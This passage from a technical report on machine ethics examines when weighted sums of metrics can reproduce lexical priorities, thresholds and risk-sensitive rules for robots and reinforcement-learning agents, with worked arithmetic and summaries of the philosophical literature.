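Kagan objects that someone could describe another matched pair in which the killing does seem far worse than the letting die. The same reasoning would then prove both that killing is worse in itself and that it isn't. He also asks why the factors should add rather than, say, multiply. If they multiply, changing one makes no difference when another is zero.

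A view often credited to Kant holds that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. A weighted sum of virtue and happiness would need a weight on happiness that is both positive and negative.

In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) replies that the trouble comes from adding the values of parts that overlap. As he defines parts, "she is virtuous" and "she is happy" both contain the weaker claim "she is virtuous or happy", so adding their values counts that claim twice, a mistake he would call the "Naive Additive Fallacy". If the parts do not overlap, he argues, additivity places almost no limit on how anyone values whole situations.

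To see how this works, suppose a virtuous, happy person's situation is worth 9, a vicious, happy person's is worth 0, and the two unhappy cases are worth 3 each. Four non-overlapping parts reproduce these values:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| She is not both virtuous and happy | −4 |
| She is not both virtuous and unhappy | 2 |
| She is not both vicious and happy | 5 |
| She is not both vicious and unhappy | 2 |

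Three of these are true in each situation. For the virtuous, happy person, the last three are true, and 2 + 5 + 2 = 9. The other cases work out the same way (author's own arithmetic).

Brown's reply seems right, but it is little help to a designer because the method is a lookup table written as a sum. It needs one number for every combination of factors, which is 1,024 numbers for ten yes-or-no factors (author's own arithmetic). The designer needs to know whether value adds up over the few metrics that the machine measures.

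Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, tests weighted sums on reasons for action. In the model he criticises, each factor is +1 if it holds and −1 if it doesn't, and you ought to act if the weighted sum is high enough. His first case is a bomb that goes off only if two switches, one in London and one in Chicago, are in opposite positions. Both are up, and two villains, unaware of each other, each plan to flip one. We ought to panic if exactly one villain gets past the guards, but not if both or neither do. So w₁ + w₂ must be below zero for the case where both do, and −w₁ − w₂ must be below zero for the case where neither does. Adding the two conditions gives 0 < 0, so no weights work.

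Defenders of the model can answer that the basic reason to panic is that the bomb will go off, not that a villain is getting past the guards, and that adding a factor for the explosion makes the sum work. Keeling accepts that this answer is reasonable. It is also good engineering advice, since a metric that measures the outcome directly often removes an interaction between its causes.

He thinks a simpler pair of cases is harder to explain away. A witness asked whether two defendants both entered a bank should say yes only if she saw both, but if asked whether either did, she should say yes if she saw at least one. The factors are the same in both cases. If she saw just one defendant, equal weights give a sum of 0 for both questions, so the model must answer them the same way, whether or not it treats 0 as enough for a yes. Unequal weights also fail, because one of the defendants alone would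 then determine the answer.

Adding a constant handles each case. With weights of 1, a constant of −1 makes the sum positive only if the witness saw both, and a constant of +1 makes it positive if she saw at least one (author's arithmetic). Keeling argues that this repair fails as a theory of reasons. A designer who only wants the right answers can use it, as long as the score includes the question she was asked as an input.

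Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons* goes further than any of these cases. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* describes it as the view that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or a reason against it. The opposite view, *atomism*, holds that a reason keeps its direction in every case. A weighted sum assumes more than atomism, because each weight keeps its size as well as its sign. If Dancy is right about every feature a machine could measure, no fixed list of weights will work for every situation.

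Dancy's critics doubt that the claim holds so widely. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that Dancy's examples involve reasons that rest on deeper ones, and that some principles look invariant. For instance, the fact that an act makes a non-rational being suffer seems always to count against it. Cullity (2018), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a middle position, that some considerations always count the same way and others vary. McKeever and Ridge, in *Turning on Default Reasons*, raise the worry that holism misses an obvious difference between kinds of consideration. The colour of a shoelace might be a reason in some odd context, but it is surely not on a par with pain.

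The middle position suggests choosing metrics such as injury, where more is plausibly always worse, over metrics such as waiting time, whose value depends on what the wait achieves. But even if more injury is always worse, its weight relative to other considerations may still vary between cases. A weighted sum is an exceptionless principle for what to do overall, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* presents W. D. Ross as seeing no use in such principles, though he accepted general principles about which considerations count for or against an act.

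### Compromises that no weights can pick

A weighted sum can also fail when the metrics do not interact and everyone agrees that more of each is better. Suppose a robot can guard one of two people or stand between them (author's own example). The metrics are each person's distance from danger in metres, and the last three columns give the weighted sum for three pairs of weights.

| Option | First person | Second person | Weights 1, 1 | Weights 3, 1 | Weights 1, 3 |
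|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the first | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Guard the second | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Stand between them | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 |

Standing between them never gets the highest score with any positive weights. It scores 4 × (w₁ + w₂), while the other two options score 10w₁ and 10w₂, which average 5 × (w₁ + w₂). The higher of those two scores is at least their average, so it is always greater than 4 × (w₁ + w₂).

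On a graph with one metric on each axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line. Maximising the sum means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last available option. The options that can't be improved on one metric without a loss on the other form the *trade-off curve*, also called the Pareto frontier. If the curve has a dent, the last option the line touches is always on one side of the dent, so no choice of weights selects an option inside it. If the compromise were at (6, 6), it would lie beyond the straight line joining the options on either side, and equal weights would pick it.

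Under many ethical rules, (4, 4) would be the best option. One such rule is to make the less safe person as safe as possible. Another is lexical priority with 4 metres or more counted as good enough, even if the first person has priority. Guarding the first person and standing between the two then tie on the first metric, and standing between them wins on the second. Without the threshold, lexical priority would leave the second person at zero.

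The compromise can score higher than either extreme if the metrics are transformed non-linearly before they are added. The square roots of the distances add up to about 3.2 for each extreme and 4 for the compromise. Capping each distance at 4 metres gives 4 for each extreme and 8 for the compromise (author's own arithmetic). Akay and colleagues acknowledge that the shape of the trade-off curve can cause problems for a plain weighted sum, and point to non-linear ways of combining metrics as the solution. A designer who tunes only the weights may see the robot jump from guarding one person to guarding the other without realising that no choice of weights would make it pick the compromise.

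### Why good-enough thresholds need capped metrics

Good-enough thresholds defeat weighted sums of the raw metrics even when the reasoner compares just two options at a time. Let the first metric have priority and be good enough at 2, and let higher be better on both. The rules then give these verdicts:

- (2, 0) beats (1, 5), because only the first option is good enough on the first metric.
- (2, 5) beats (3, 0), because both are good enough on the first metric and the second metric decides.

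The first verdict requires 2w₁ > w₁ + 5w₂, so w₁ > 5w₂. The second requires 2w₁ + 5w₂ > 3w₁, so w₁ < 5w₂. No weights satisfy both (author's own arithmetic). To match both verdicts, the sum would have to value the step from 1 to 2 on the first metric more than the step from 2 to 3, but a single weight values them equally.

The designer can solve the problem by capping the first metric at 2 and then applying weights of 6 and 1. The option (2, 0) scores 12 and (1, 5) scores 11. The option (2, 5) scores 17, while (3, 0) counts as (2, 0) and scores 12. These weights work as long as the first metric takes whole values and the second runs from 0 to 5 (author's own arithmetic).

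Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, use a more general version of this repair to describe how people choose laptops. They give the same number to all levels that a person regards as tied. One buyer in their data looked first at speed, then at memory, then at brand, but did not care whether the brand was Dell or Compaq as long as it was one of them. A lexical rule could reproduce this buyer's ranking only by treating the two brands as one level. Of the 69 business students in the study, 28 were best fitted by a lexical rule with tied levels, 14 by a strict lexical rule, and 23 by an ordinary weighted model that allowed trade-offs. Laptop choices show nothing about ethics, but these results suggest that ties are common in human rules and that a lexical model without tied levels leaves them out.

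Each metric has to be capped separately before the addition. A cap on the total would not help, because the total does not show which metric supplied the points.

### How large the weights must be for lexical priority

Once the metrics are capped, the weights have to stop lower metrics from outvoting higher ones. The condition comes from the hardest case. Suppose one option is better on some metric by the smallest possible step, ties on everything above it, and is as bad as possible on everything below it, where its rival is as good as possible. The rules still prefer the first option. The weighted sum agrees only if

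weight × smallest step > the sum, over all lower metrics, of weight × range

where a metric's range is the difference between its highest and lowest values. If the sum gets the hardest case right, it gets every other case right too, because any other pair has a larger gain or a smaller loss. Kohli and Jedidi prove that a weighted sum matches lexical priority if, and only if, the condition holds for every metric. If some combinations of values can never occur, smaller weights may be enough.

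For three metrics scored from 0 to 10 in whole steps, the calculation starts at the bottom:

1. Give the lowest metric a weight of 1.
2. The middle weight must be more than 1 × 10, so the smallest whole number is 11.
3. The top weight must be more than 11 × 10 + 1 × 10 = 120, so it is 121.

With these weights, (5, 0, 0) scores 605 and (4, 10, 10) scores 604, so the option that is better on the top metric wins by one point (author's own arithmetic).

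The weights 121, 11 and 1 are powers of 11, the number of values each metric can take. The score is therefore a number in base 11, with one digit for each metric. Two scores are ordered by the first digit where they differ, which is lexical order. When the metrics have different numbers of values, the base varies from digit to digit. Kohli and Jedidi compare this to hours, minutes and seconds.

For example, if the 2019 robot applies its top three rules to distances rounded to the nearest centimetre and capped at its thresholds, both distances from danger run from 0 to 150. The distance to the objective runs from 50, where it is good enough, to 391, roughly the diagonal of the arena. If the robot's distance from danger has a weight of 1, the distance to the objective needs a weight of −151, negative because shorter is better, and the human's distance from danger needs 51,642. The late interception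 from the opening table then scores 7,728,280, the early one 7,719,270, and going straight to the objective 2,574,700 (author's own arithmetic). This matches the order the rules give, which the equal-weight sum got wrong. The tie-breaker would need further terms and its switch.

The weights fix only the order of the options, and the gaps between scores have no meaning. Weights of 1,000, 20 and 1, for example, produce the same ranking of whole-step metrics as 121, 11 and 1. Kohli and Jedidi therefore warn against reading such weights as measures of value. The weights here don't show that the human's safety is 51,642 times as important as the robot's.

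The condition also explains why no penalty for death was large enough in the earlier example, which scored injuries at −10 and deaths at −100. The number of injuries had no upper limit, so the range of that metric was infinite. A building with 50 people can have at most 50 injuries, so a penalty of −501 for a death outweighs them all (author's own arithmetic).

Not every designer will want lexical priority. Kagan (1992), in *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, points out that a moral constraint can have a finite threshold. Someone may hold that it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two but permissible if it saves enough people, and five could in principle be enough. A weighted sum can express this threshold. If killing someone has between four and five times the weight of saving a life, saving four people does not justify it and saving five does (author's own arithmetic). Weights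 too small for lexical priority may therefore be correct for a rule with a threshold, and they match the wrong rule only when the reasoner treats the constraint as absolute.

### What finer measurement costs

The weights grow quickly as the steps shrink. If the same three metrics run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1, the middle weight times 0.1 must be more than 10, so the middle weight has to be 101. The top weight times 0.1 must be more than 101 × 10 + 10 = 1,020, so the top weight has to be 10,201, compared with 121 with steps of 1 (author's own arithmetic).

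With eight metrics of this kind, the sum needs more distinct scores than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent exactly. Most programs store such numbers in *double precision*, a 64-bit format that represents every whole number exactly only up to 2⁵³, about 9.0 × 10¹⁵. Each metric takes 101 values when counted in tenths, so eight metrics need 101⁸ different scores, about 1.08 × 10¹⁶. An option with 10 on every metric then gets the same stored score as an option with 9.9 on the lowest metric and 10 on the rest, so the program reports a tie even though the first option wins under the rules. Seven such metrics still fit, as do fifteen metrics in whole steps (author's own arithmetic). Exact whole-number arithmetic, which many programming languages offer, avoids the limit but is somewhat slower.

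Search methods can have trouble well before that. Penlington and colleagues warn that very unequal weights make the sum *ill-conditioned*, meaning that it rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others, so methods that follow its slope become numerically unstable. Large weights from the start can also keep the search from considering the lower rules while it improves the top one. This is partly why they change the weights during the search.

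Coarser steps allow smaller weights. If the 2019 robot rounded to the nearest ten centimetres, weights of 560, −16 and 1 per step would be enough for its top three rules, instead of 51,642, −151 and 1 (author's own arithmetic). The robot would then ignore differences of a few centimetres in a person's safety, which may be acceptable if its sensors are no more accurate than that.

If the first metric has no smallest step, no finite weights work, as Debreu's result implies. A small enough gain on the first metric will always add less to the score than a gain of 1 on the second. With weights of 10,201 and 101, for example, a gain of 0.001 on the first adds about 10 points, while a gain of 1 on the second adds 101 (author's own arithmetic). Raising the first weight only lowers the threshold below which this happens.

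For a finite list of options, some weights always work because the list contains a smallest difference. But in a search, the designer does not know in advance which options will come up, and each new pair may need larger weights than the last. The designer therefore has to fix the smallest possible difference beforehand by rounding the metrics.

### Strict priority in psychology and linguistics

Psychologists found the same condition when they studied *take-the-best*, a rule of thumb that Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed for judging which of two things is greater, such as which of two cities has more people. The person checks yes-or-no cues (for example, whether a city is a national capital), starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that favours either option, so later cues cannot change the verdict.

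Kohli and Jedidi report that Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage proved that a weighted sum of yes-or-no cues gives the same order as lexical priority if each weight is larger than the sum of all the weights below it. Such weights are called *noncompensatory*, because no combination of lower cues can compensate for a higher one. For three cues, weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet this condition, but 5, 4 and 3 do not, because 4 and 3 add up to more than 5. This is the condition for lexical priority when each cue has a step and a range of 1.

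Each extra yes-or-no criterion only doubles the largest weight. Double precision has room for 53 such criteria, compared with seven metrics in steps of 0.1 (author's own arithmetic). A designer who can put the rules in a strict order and state each one as something a plan either satisfies or violates can therefore use a weighted sum with little trouble. But such rules treat a near miss and a disaster as the same violation.

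Linguists have compared strict ranking and weighting as rival theories of how languages work. In *Optimality Theory*, which Alan Prince and Paul Smolensky introduced in 1993, each language has its own ranking of a set of constraints on pronunciation, and a single violation of a higher constraint is worse than any number of violations of lower ones. In *harmonic grammar*, each constraint has a weight and the penalties add up. Harmonic grammar can reproduce a strict ranking if a word can violate each constraint only a limited number of times. Without such a limit, the penalties from lower constraints can add up to more than any weight given to a higher one, as the injuries did.

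The theories also differ over whether minor violations can together outweigh a more serious one. Japanese speakers often pronounce the borrowed word *doggu* ("dog") as *dokku*, but they keep the *gg* in *eggu* ("egg") and the *g* in *bagu* ("bug"). One constraint penalises double voiced consonants such as *gg*, another penalises two voiced consonants in the same word, such as *d* and *g*, and a third penalises changing the borrowed sound. Suppose the first two have a weight of 2 and the third a weight of 3. Keeping *doggu* then has a penalty of 4 and changing it has a penalty of 3, so speakers change it. Keeping *eggu* or *bagu* has a penalty of only 2, so speakers leave them unchanged (author's own arithmetic). With these three constraints, no strict ranking gives all three results, because any ranking that changes *doggu* also changes *eggu* or *bagu*.

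An ethical code could let two lesser wrongs together outweigh a duty that neither would outweigh alone. A weighted sum can easily represent such a code, but strict priority cannot. If the designer's reasoner follows strict priority, though, the sum fails to match it whenever lesser wrongs together outweigh a higher duty, so the weights must be large enough to prevent this.

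## Uncertain outcomes

Weights that reproduce lexical priority when every outcome is certain can fail to do so when outcomes are uncertain. For example, the weights 121, 11 and 1 are just large enough for three metrics scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10. A robot might have to choose between a certain outcome of (10, 0, 0) and a gamble that gives (9, 10, 10) with probability p and (10, 10, 10) otherwise. The certain outcome scores 1,210. The gamble's two outcomes score 1,209 and 1,330, so its expected score is 1,330 − 121p. The gamble therefore scores higher whenever p is below 120/121, or about 99% (author's own arithmetic).

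The original rules do not cover gambles. The most direct extension averages each metric over the possible outcomes and compares the averages in order of priority. A gamble with probability p of lowering the top metric from 10 to 9 averages 10 − p on that metric, so the extended rule rejects it for any p above zero, even one in a billion. The combined score still accepts the same gamble when p is 98%.

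A larger top weight narrows the disagreement but cannot eliminate it. With a top weight of W and the other weights unchanged, the gamble scores higher whenever p is below 120/W. Even with a weight of 1.2 million, it scores higher whenever p is below one in 10,000. Rounding the metrics solved the problem when outcomes were certain, but it doesn't help here because a change in probability can still change an average by an arbitrarily small amount. The averages do change in steps if the robot estimates them from a fixed number of simulated runs. With 1,000 runs per option, the step is 0.001, and weights of 100,020,001, 10,001 and 1 match the extended rule (author's own arithmetic). But a single unlucky run in a thousand would then decide between two options, and that run could easily be due to chance.

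Good-enough thresholds also raise the question of whether to cap a metric before or after averaging it. Suppose one plan leaves the human 1.4 metres from danger for certain, and another has an even chance of leaving them 0.2 metres or 3 metres away. The second plan averages 1.6 metres, which is beyond the 2019 robot's threshold of 1.5, so it scores higher. If the robot caps each distance at 1.5 metres first, the second plan averages only 0.85 metres and the certain plan scores higher (author's own arithmetic). Capping first seems clearly better, because the extra distance in the better outcome does not help a person who ends up 0.2 metres from danger.

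### The continuity axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s exactly when an expected score can match a ranking of uncertain prospects. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out their four axioms. Two are completeness and transitivity, which now apply to uncertain prospects instead of certain options. The other two are:

1. *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not change which is better. If a coin toss leads to the same result on heads whatever the agent chooses, only the result on tails should matter.
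2. *Continuity*: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

A ranking satisfies all four conditions if and only if it matches the order given by some score's expected value. The designer can then change only the score's zero and unit, because the relative sizes of the gaps between scores now matter.

Lexical priority violates the last axiom. In the opening example, let A be (10, 10, 10), B be (10, 0, 0) and C be (9, 10, 10). The rules rank A above B and B above C. Any mixture of A and C with some chance of C averages less than 10 on the top metric, so it is worse than B. With no chance of C, the mixture is just A, which is better than B, so no mixture is exactly as good as B.

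Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a ranking which satisfies the other three axioms still has an expected utility, but the utility may have to be a list of numbers. To compare two prospects, one averages each number over the possible outcomes and then compares the two lists in lexical order. The extended rule above does this with the three metrics, so it is a consistent way to choose under risk even though no single expected score matches it. Lists also leave the designer more freedom than a single number does, because adding a multiple of a higher-priority number to a lower-priority one never changes the ranking. The lower-priority number counts only when the higher-priority ones are equal.

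### One infinitely bad outcome

Hausner's theorem does not specify the length of the list. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two numbers are enough in a simple case, where exactly one kind of outcome is "infinitely bad" and all the others trade off normally. Their key assumption, *Safety First*, is that any prospect with some chance of the bad outcome, however small, is worse than every prospect with no such chance. They keep continuity only for the safe outcomes and the other three axioms for everything.

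They derive a utility with two parts from these assumptions. A safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is an ordinary utility, and the bad outcome gets (−1, 0). After averaging, the first part is minus the probability of the bad outcome, and the second part breaks ties. For example, a plan with a 10% chance of the bad outcome and a utility of 50 otherwise averages (−0.1, 45). It ranks above a plan with the same risk and a utility of 40, which averages (−0.1, 36), but below a completely safe plan with a utility of 1 (author's own arithmetic).

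In the paper's planning example, an agent moves between states for four steps. Some states give rewards, and every move out of a green, red or blue state carries a 10% chance of disaster. From the green state, the agent should give up a high reward on the right and go left, where it will be safer. From the red state, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right for the larger reward. The agent has to track both the probability of safety and the expected reward.

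Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that cannot be traded off at all may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may suffice for a particular task in a known, fixed environment. For a finite list of plans, a large enough penalty always works, as it does under certainty.

Their example also relies on an exact tie. Two real plans almost never have exactly the same estimated risk, so the second number would rarely affect the choice. Tiny differences in distance caused the same problem for the 2019 robot under strict lexical priority.

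### How much risk should count

Philosophers have debated how a rule with absolute priority should apply to an act that only might break it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, finds problems with every answer.

An absolute rule forbids far too much if it rules out every act that has any chance of violating it. Almost any act might break a promise the agent has forgotten making, so an absolute duty to keep promises would forbid nearly everything. Rules that aim at a good have the same problem. Someone who ranks artistic masterpieces above any amount of lesser goods would have to donate only to art schools, and never to the poor, as long as art schools had any chance of producing a masterpiece. But a rule that applies only when a violation is certain would almost never apply, because almost nothing is certain.

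The obvious compromise is to forbid an act only when its risk of breaking an absolute rule exceeds a threshold. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, test this with a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, and nobody is certain whether he is acting on purpose. Suppose killing him is absolutely wrong if he is not acting on purpose, and a rescuer may shoot only if at least 95% certain that he is. Now suppose two such skiers are on different slopes, with independent intentions, and the rescuer is 96% certain about each. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that both skiers are acting on purpose is 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92% (author's own arithmetic), so shooting both is forbidden.

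Huemer thinks this violates the plausible principle that if each of two acts is right whether or not you do the other, then it is right to do both. He prefers to illustrate the conflict with criminal trials, because many absolutists would allow the shooting even if the skier were innocent. For a robot, the conflict means that the verdict depends on where one plan ends and the next begins. Two risky errands could be permissible as separate plans but forbidden as a single plan, even if the robot makes the same movements.

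One might accept this and apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts. Huemer answers that a criminal justice system convicts so many people that it will almost certainly punish someone innocent, however careful each trial is. If each conviction is 99.9% certain, the probability that all are correct falls below 95% at the 52nd (author's own arithmetic). Whose acts belong to the sequence is also unclear. Counting other people's acts raises the standard of proof with every trial that anyone holds, while counting only one's own may mean that two jurors in the same trial need different standards because one has served before. The maker of a fleet of robots would have to decide whether each robot has its own allowance of risk or all share one.

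### Three replies and how well they work

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, defend the threshold by appealing to the individualism of deontological ethics, which puts rules and duties before good results. If an absolute rule protects individuals, the risk that matters is the risk to each person. The rescuer may shoot both skiers because the risk of wronging each of them is only 4%, and no single person bears the combined 8%.

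Huemer considers a view of this kind and grants that it helps, although two risky acts towards the same person can still be permissible separately and forbidden together. His main objection is a case where a soldier has three ways to end a just war, each of which would save many more lives than would be lost. The threshold is a 10% risk to any one innocent person.

| Tactic | Greatest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths (author's own arithmetic) | Per-person threshold |
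|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | Forbidden |
| Bomb a building with 500 people, who are either all non-combatants or all soldiers | 10% | 50 | Permissible |
| Destroy one of ten cities, picked at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 | Permissible |

A rule that forbids only the first tactic can't be right. A designer could add a limit on the total expected number of victims, but acts that are each permissible on their own could again exceed it together.

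Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, rejects multiplying probabilities by values, and counts threshold views as a version of this practice. He argues that the practice makes sense for someone trying to produce as much of some value as possible, but that deontologists don't understand their rules this way. On his view, the rules apply to intentional acts, and risk changes which act a person is performing.

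Tenenbaum's example is a truck driver who could save days by crossing farmland where children often play, but would not see them from the cab. Crossing is wrong, and no less so in July, when the children are on holiday and more of them are likely to be there. In September, an enforced rule keeps the children away during the harvest, and if the truck is carrying food for people in a famine at that time, he thinks the driver plausibly has a duty to cross.

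This avoids a running total of risk, since the rule depends only on what kind of act each crossing is. But somebody still has to program the boundary between the kinds. Tenenbaum agrees that whether an act is permissible can depend on how likely it is to have a certain result. If the chance of meeting a child fell a little every day from July to September, the verdict would change on a particular day, and a machine would need a way to determine which one.

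His view suits a score surprisingly well. The kind of act the machine is choosing is certain, even if the consequences are not. A yes-or-no metric for forbidden kinds of act is therefore never uncertain, and a penalty larger than the combined range of everything else in the score will always outweigh it (author's own reasoning).

Another proposal is to ignore very small probabilities. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this *discounting* and notes that it lets absolutist theories give enough guidance under risk. But the cutoff is still a threshold. If a machine ignores any chance of a violation below one in a million and performs a million independent acts, each with a risk just under that level, it has about a 63% chance of at least one violation (author's own arithmetic). The designer must also make the machine ignore small risks, not small differences between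 risks, because ignoring differences can produce the kind of cycle described earlier.

### Where a risk threshold can go in a score

No expected score over outcomes can reproduce a good-enough threshold on risk. Suppose the designer treats every risk of injury up to 5% as good enough. Two otherwise identical plans, one with a 4% risk and one with no risk, must then have equal expected scores. This requires an injury to score the same as no injury, but then an otherwise identical plan with a 50% risk would also have the same expected score (author's own example).

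The designer can avoid this by scoring plans directly. A planner can simulate each plan many times to estimate its risk, cap the estimate or compare it with the threshold, and include the result in the score as a metric. This would work for a search like the one Bremner and colleagues suggest, but not for a learning agent that receives rewards only for outcomes, because a single outcome does not show how likely it was.

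### Hypothetical retrospection

A different approach is to ask whether the agent could defend its choice afterwards, however things turned out. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this *hypothetical retrospection*, and *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) turns it into a program. The paper's introductory example offers a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. Someone who tosses the coin and loses can still say that the chance was worth taking, but someone who takes the apple cannot justify passing up a good chance of something far better.

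The program lists the possible outcomes of each action and, for each one, constructs an argument that the action was acceptable given that outcome. An outcome of another action defeats this argument if it does better on some principle, unless the agent's own action had better prospects beforehand. The program picks an action for which none of these arguments is defeated. If there isn't one, it picks the action most likely to lead to an outcome for which the argument is undefeated.

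Kolker and colleagues test the program on an automated library that could recommend a book to a student the night before an exam. The library's only evidence that the book is useful comes from other students' borrowing records. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 30% to 54%, with a 5% chance that those other students find out. If a pass is worth 1 and discovery is worth −1, the program recommends the book, because the expected utility is 0.49 instead of 0.30. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility falls to 0.29 and the program does not recommend it (this report's arithmetic, from their probabilities).

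These verdicts agree with an ordinary expected score. With a single scale of utility, the program always picks the option with the highest expected utility, provided no other option ties with it. The program can choose badly when there is a tie, because under the printed procedure a defence fails when both actions have equal expected utility. Suppose action A gives 0 or 10 with equal chances, and action B gives 10 with a 99% chance and −500 otherwise. A has the higher expected utility, 5 against 4.9, and the program picks it. If a second action identical to A is added, each of the two defeats the other's bad outcome. Both are then defensible only half the time, while B is defensible 99% of the time, so the program picks B (author's own example). No fixed score for each action could reproduce this behaviour, and a designer is unlikely to want one that did. Letting the defence succeed on a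 tie would fix the problem.

The program can also rank utilities in classes, where anything in a higher class outweighs everything in a lower one. If discovery of the data use is in a higher class than passing the exam, the library keeps quiet however unlikely discovery is. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge this problem, noting that a tiny chance of a holiday is a poor reason to give up a free apple every day for life. They conclude that expected utility "clearly has a part to play".

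In 2025 Kolker and colleagues extended the method from single actions to whole plans, with several moral theories ranked by priority. In one of their tests, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could take some from Carla, who is also diabetic. When Carla's life is ranked first, Hal must wait, because taking the insulin puts her at some risk and that ranking rules out any risk to her. The retrospective arguments can explain this verdict to a user, but they don't make it less strict.

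### Setting weights by acceptable risk

Huemer recommends giving up absolute priority. If a reason has a finite weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when it applies with probability p. This expected score puts the soldier's three tactics in the sensible order. The weights on justice and individual rights can still be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh them. Huemer concedes that some deontologists will remain unsatisfied, but he sees no evidence that favours their absolutism over this moderate view.

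A designer who follows him needs weights that do more than give the right order under certainty. When the lower weights are 11 and 1, top weights of 121 and 1,000 rank certain outcomes identically. Under risk, a top weight of 121 allows up to a 99% chance of losing a point on the top metric in exchange for the greatest possible gain on both lower metrics, while a top weight of 1,000 allows only 12%. If the designer thinks nobody should accept more than a one-in-1,000 chance of that loss for that gain, the top weight should be 120,000. Applying the same limit to a loss on the middle metric raises the middle weight to 10,000 and the top weight to 100,010,000 (author's own arithmetic). These weights still reproduce lexical priority under certainty, but the one-in-1,000 limit is an ethical judgement that the rules do not contain.

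## Rewards over many steps, and methods that keep priorities out of the sum

A learning agent acts many times and gets feedback after each step, so the designer has to turn the score for a whole plan into a reward for each step. Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The agent looks for the policy, or way of acting in each state, with the highest expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

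total = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A weighted sum is easy to convert into a reward. Weighting the metrics at each step and then adding over the steps gives the same total as adding up each metric first and then weighting the totals. Scores that are not weighted sums generally lack this property.

Discounting involves an ethical judgement of its own. If the discount factor γ is 0.7 and the penalty for an injury is 10 points, the penalty for two injuries three steps from now is 6.86, so the agent would choose those over one injury now (author's arithmetic). A factor closer to 1 weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

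### A large enough ethical reward

In *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar prove that a weighted sum of rewards can work under certain conditions. Their method, *ethical embedding*, starts from a reward R₀ for the agent's own task and a separate ethical reward with two parts. One part, R_N, penalises norm violations, and the other, R_E, rewards praiseworthy acts. In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) defend this division because a list of duties and prohibitions leaves out acts such as charity, which are good but not obligatory.

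A policy counts as ethical if its expected total is the highest possible on both parts. Among the ethical policies, the agent should follow the one that does best at its task. The designer gives it the single reward

R₀ + w × (R_N + R_E)

and the theorem states that, if an ethical policy exists, some finite weight w makes every optimal policy ethical and as good at the task as an ethical policy can be. The proof runs as follows:

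1. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many policies that don't act at random, and it is enough to consider those.
2. An unethical policy has a lower ethical total than an ethical one. Once w is large enough, this loss outweighs anything the unethical policy gains on the task, and raising w further never reverses the result.
3. Each unethical policy therefore has a weight beyond which it loses. Since there are finitely many policies, some weight is large enough for all of them.
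4. The ethical policies all have the same ethical total, so the task reward decides between them.

To find the smallest sufficient weight, the algorithm first computes the *convex hull*, which here means the policies that are best for at least one positive value of w. It then takes the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical totals and finds the weight at which their combined totals are equal. Above that weight, the policy with the highest ethical total also has the highest combined total on the hull.

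The authors test this on a small grid game in which rubbish blocks an agent's way. The agent gets 20 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 for every other step. Pushing the rubbish into a bin earns 10 ethical points, and pushing it onto another agent costs 10. The other agent stays still on the first step half the time. The hull contains three policies:

| Policy | Task total | Ethical total | Best when w is |
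|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −5 | below 0.52 |
| Never hit the other agent | 1.43 | 1.2 | between 0.52 and 0.7 |
| Take the rubbish to a bin | 0.59 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The last two policies tie when 0.59 + 2.4w = 1.43 + 1.2w, so w = 0.7. With a weight of 0.71, the agent settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes using Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-run value of each action in each state. With a weight of 0.6, the agent would have broken no prohibition but, judging by its totals, would have taken the rubbish to a bin only half the time (author's own arithmetic).

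The required weight depends on everything else in the environment. If the goal were worth 200 points instead of 20, w would have to be above 6.1 (author's own arithmetic). A designer who changes the task or moves the agent somewhere else has to recompute the weight.

The theorem assumes that an ethical policy exists, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues define as a single policy with both the smallest possible penalties and the greatest possible praise. This assumption is stronger than the principle that "ought" implies "can", to which they compare it. If the agent can rescue someone only by breaking a minor norm, no policy meets both conditions, and the theorem doesn't apply (author's own example).

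### Several values in order of priority

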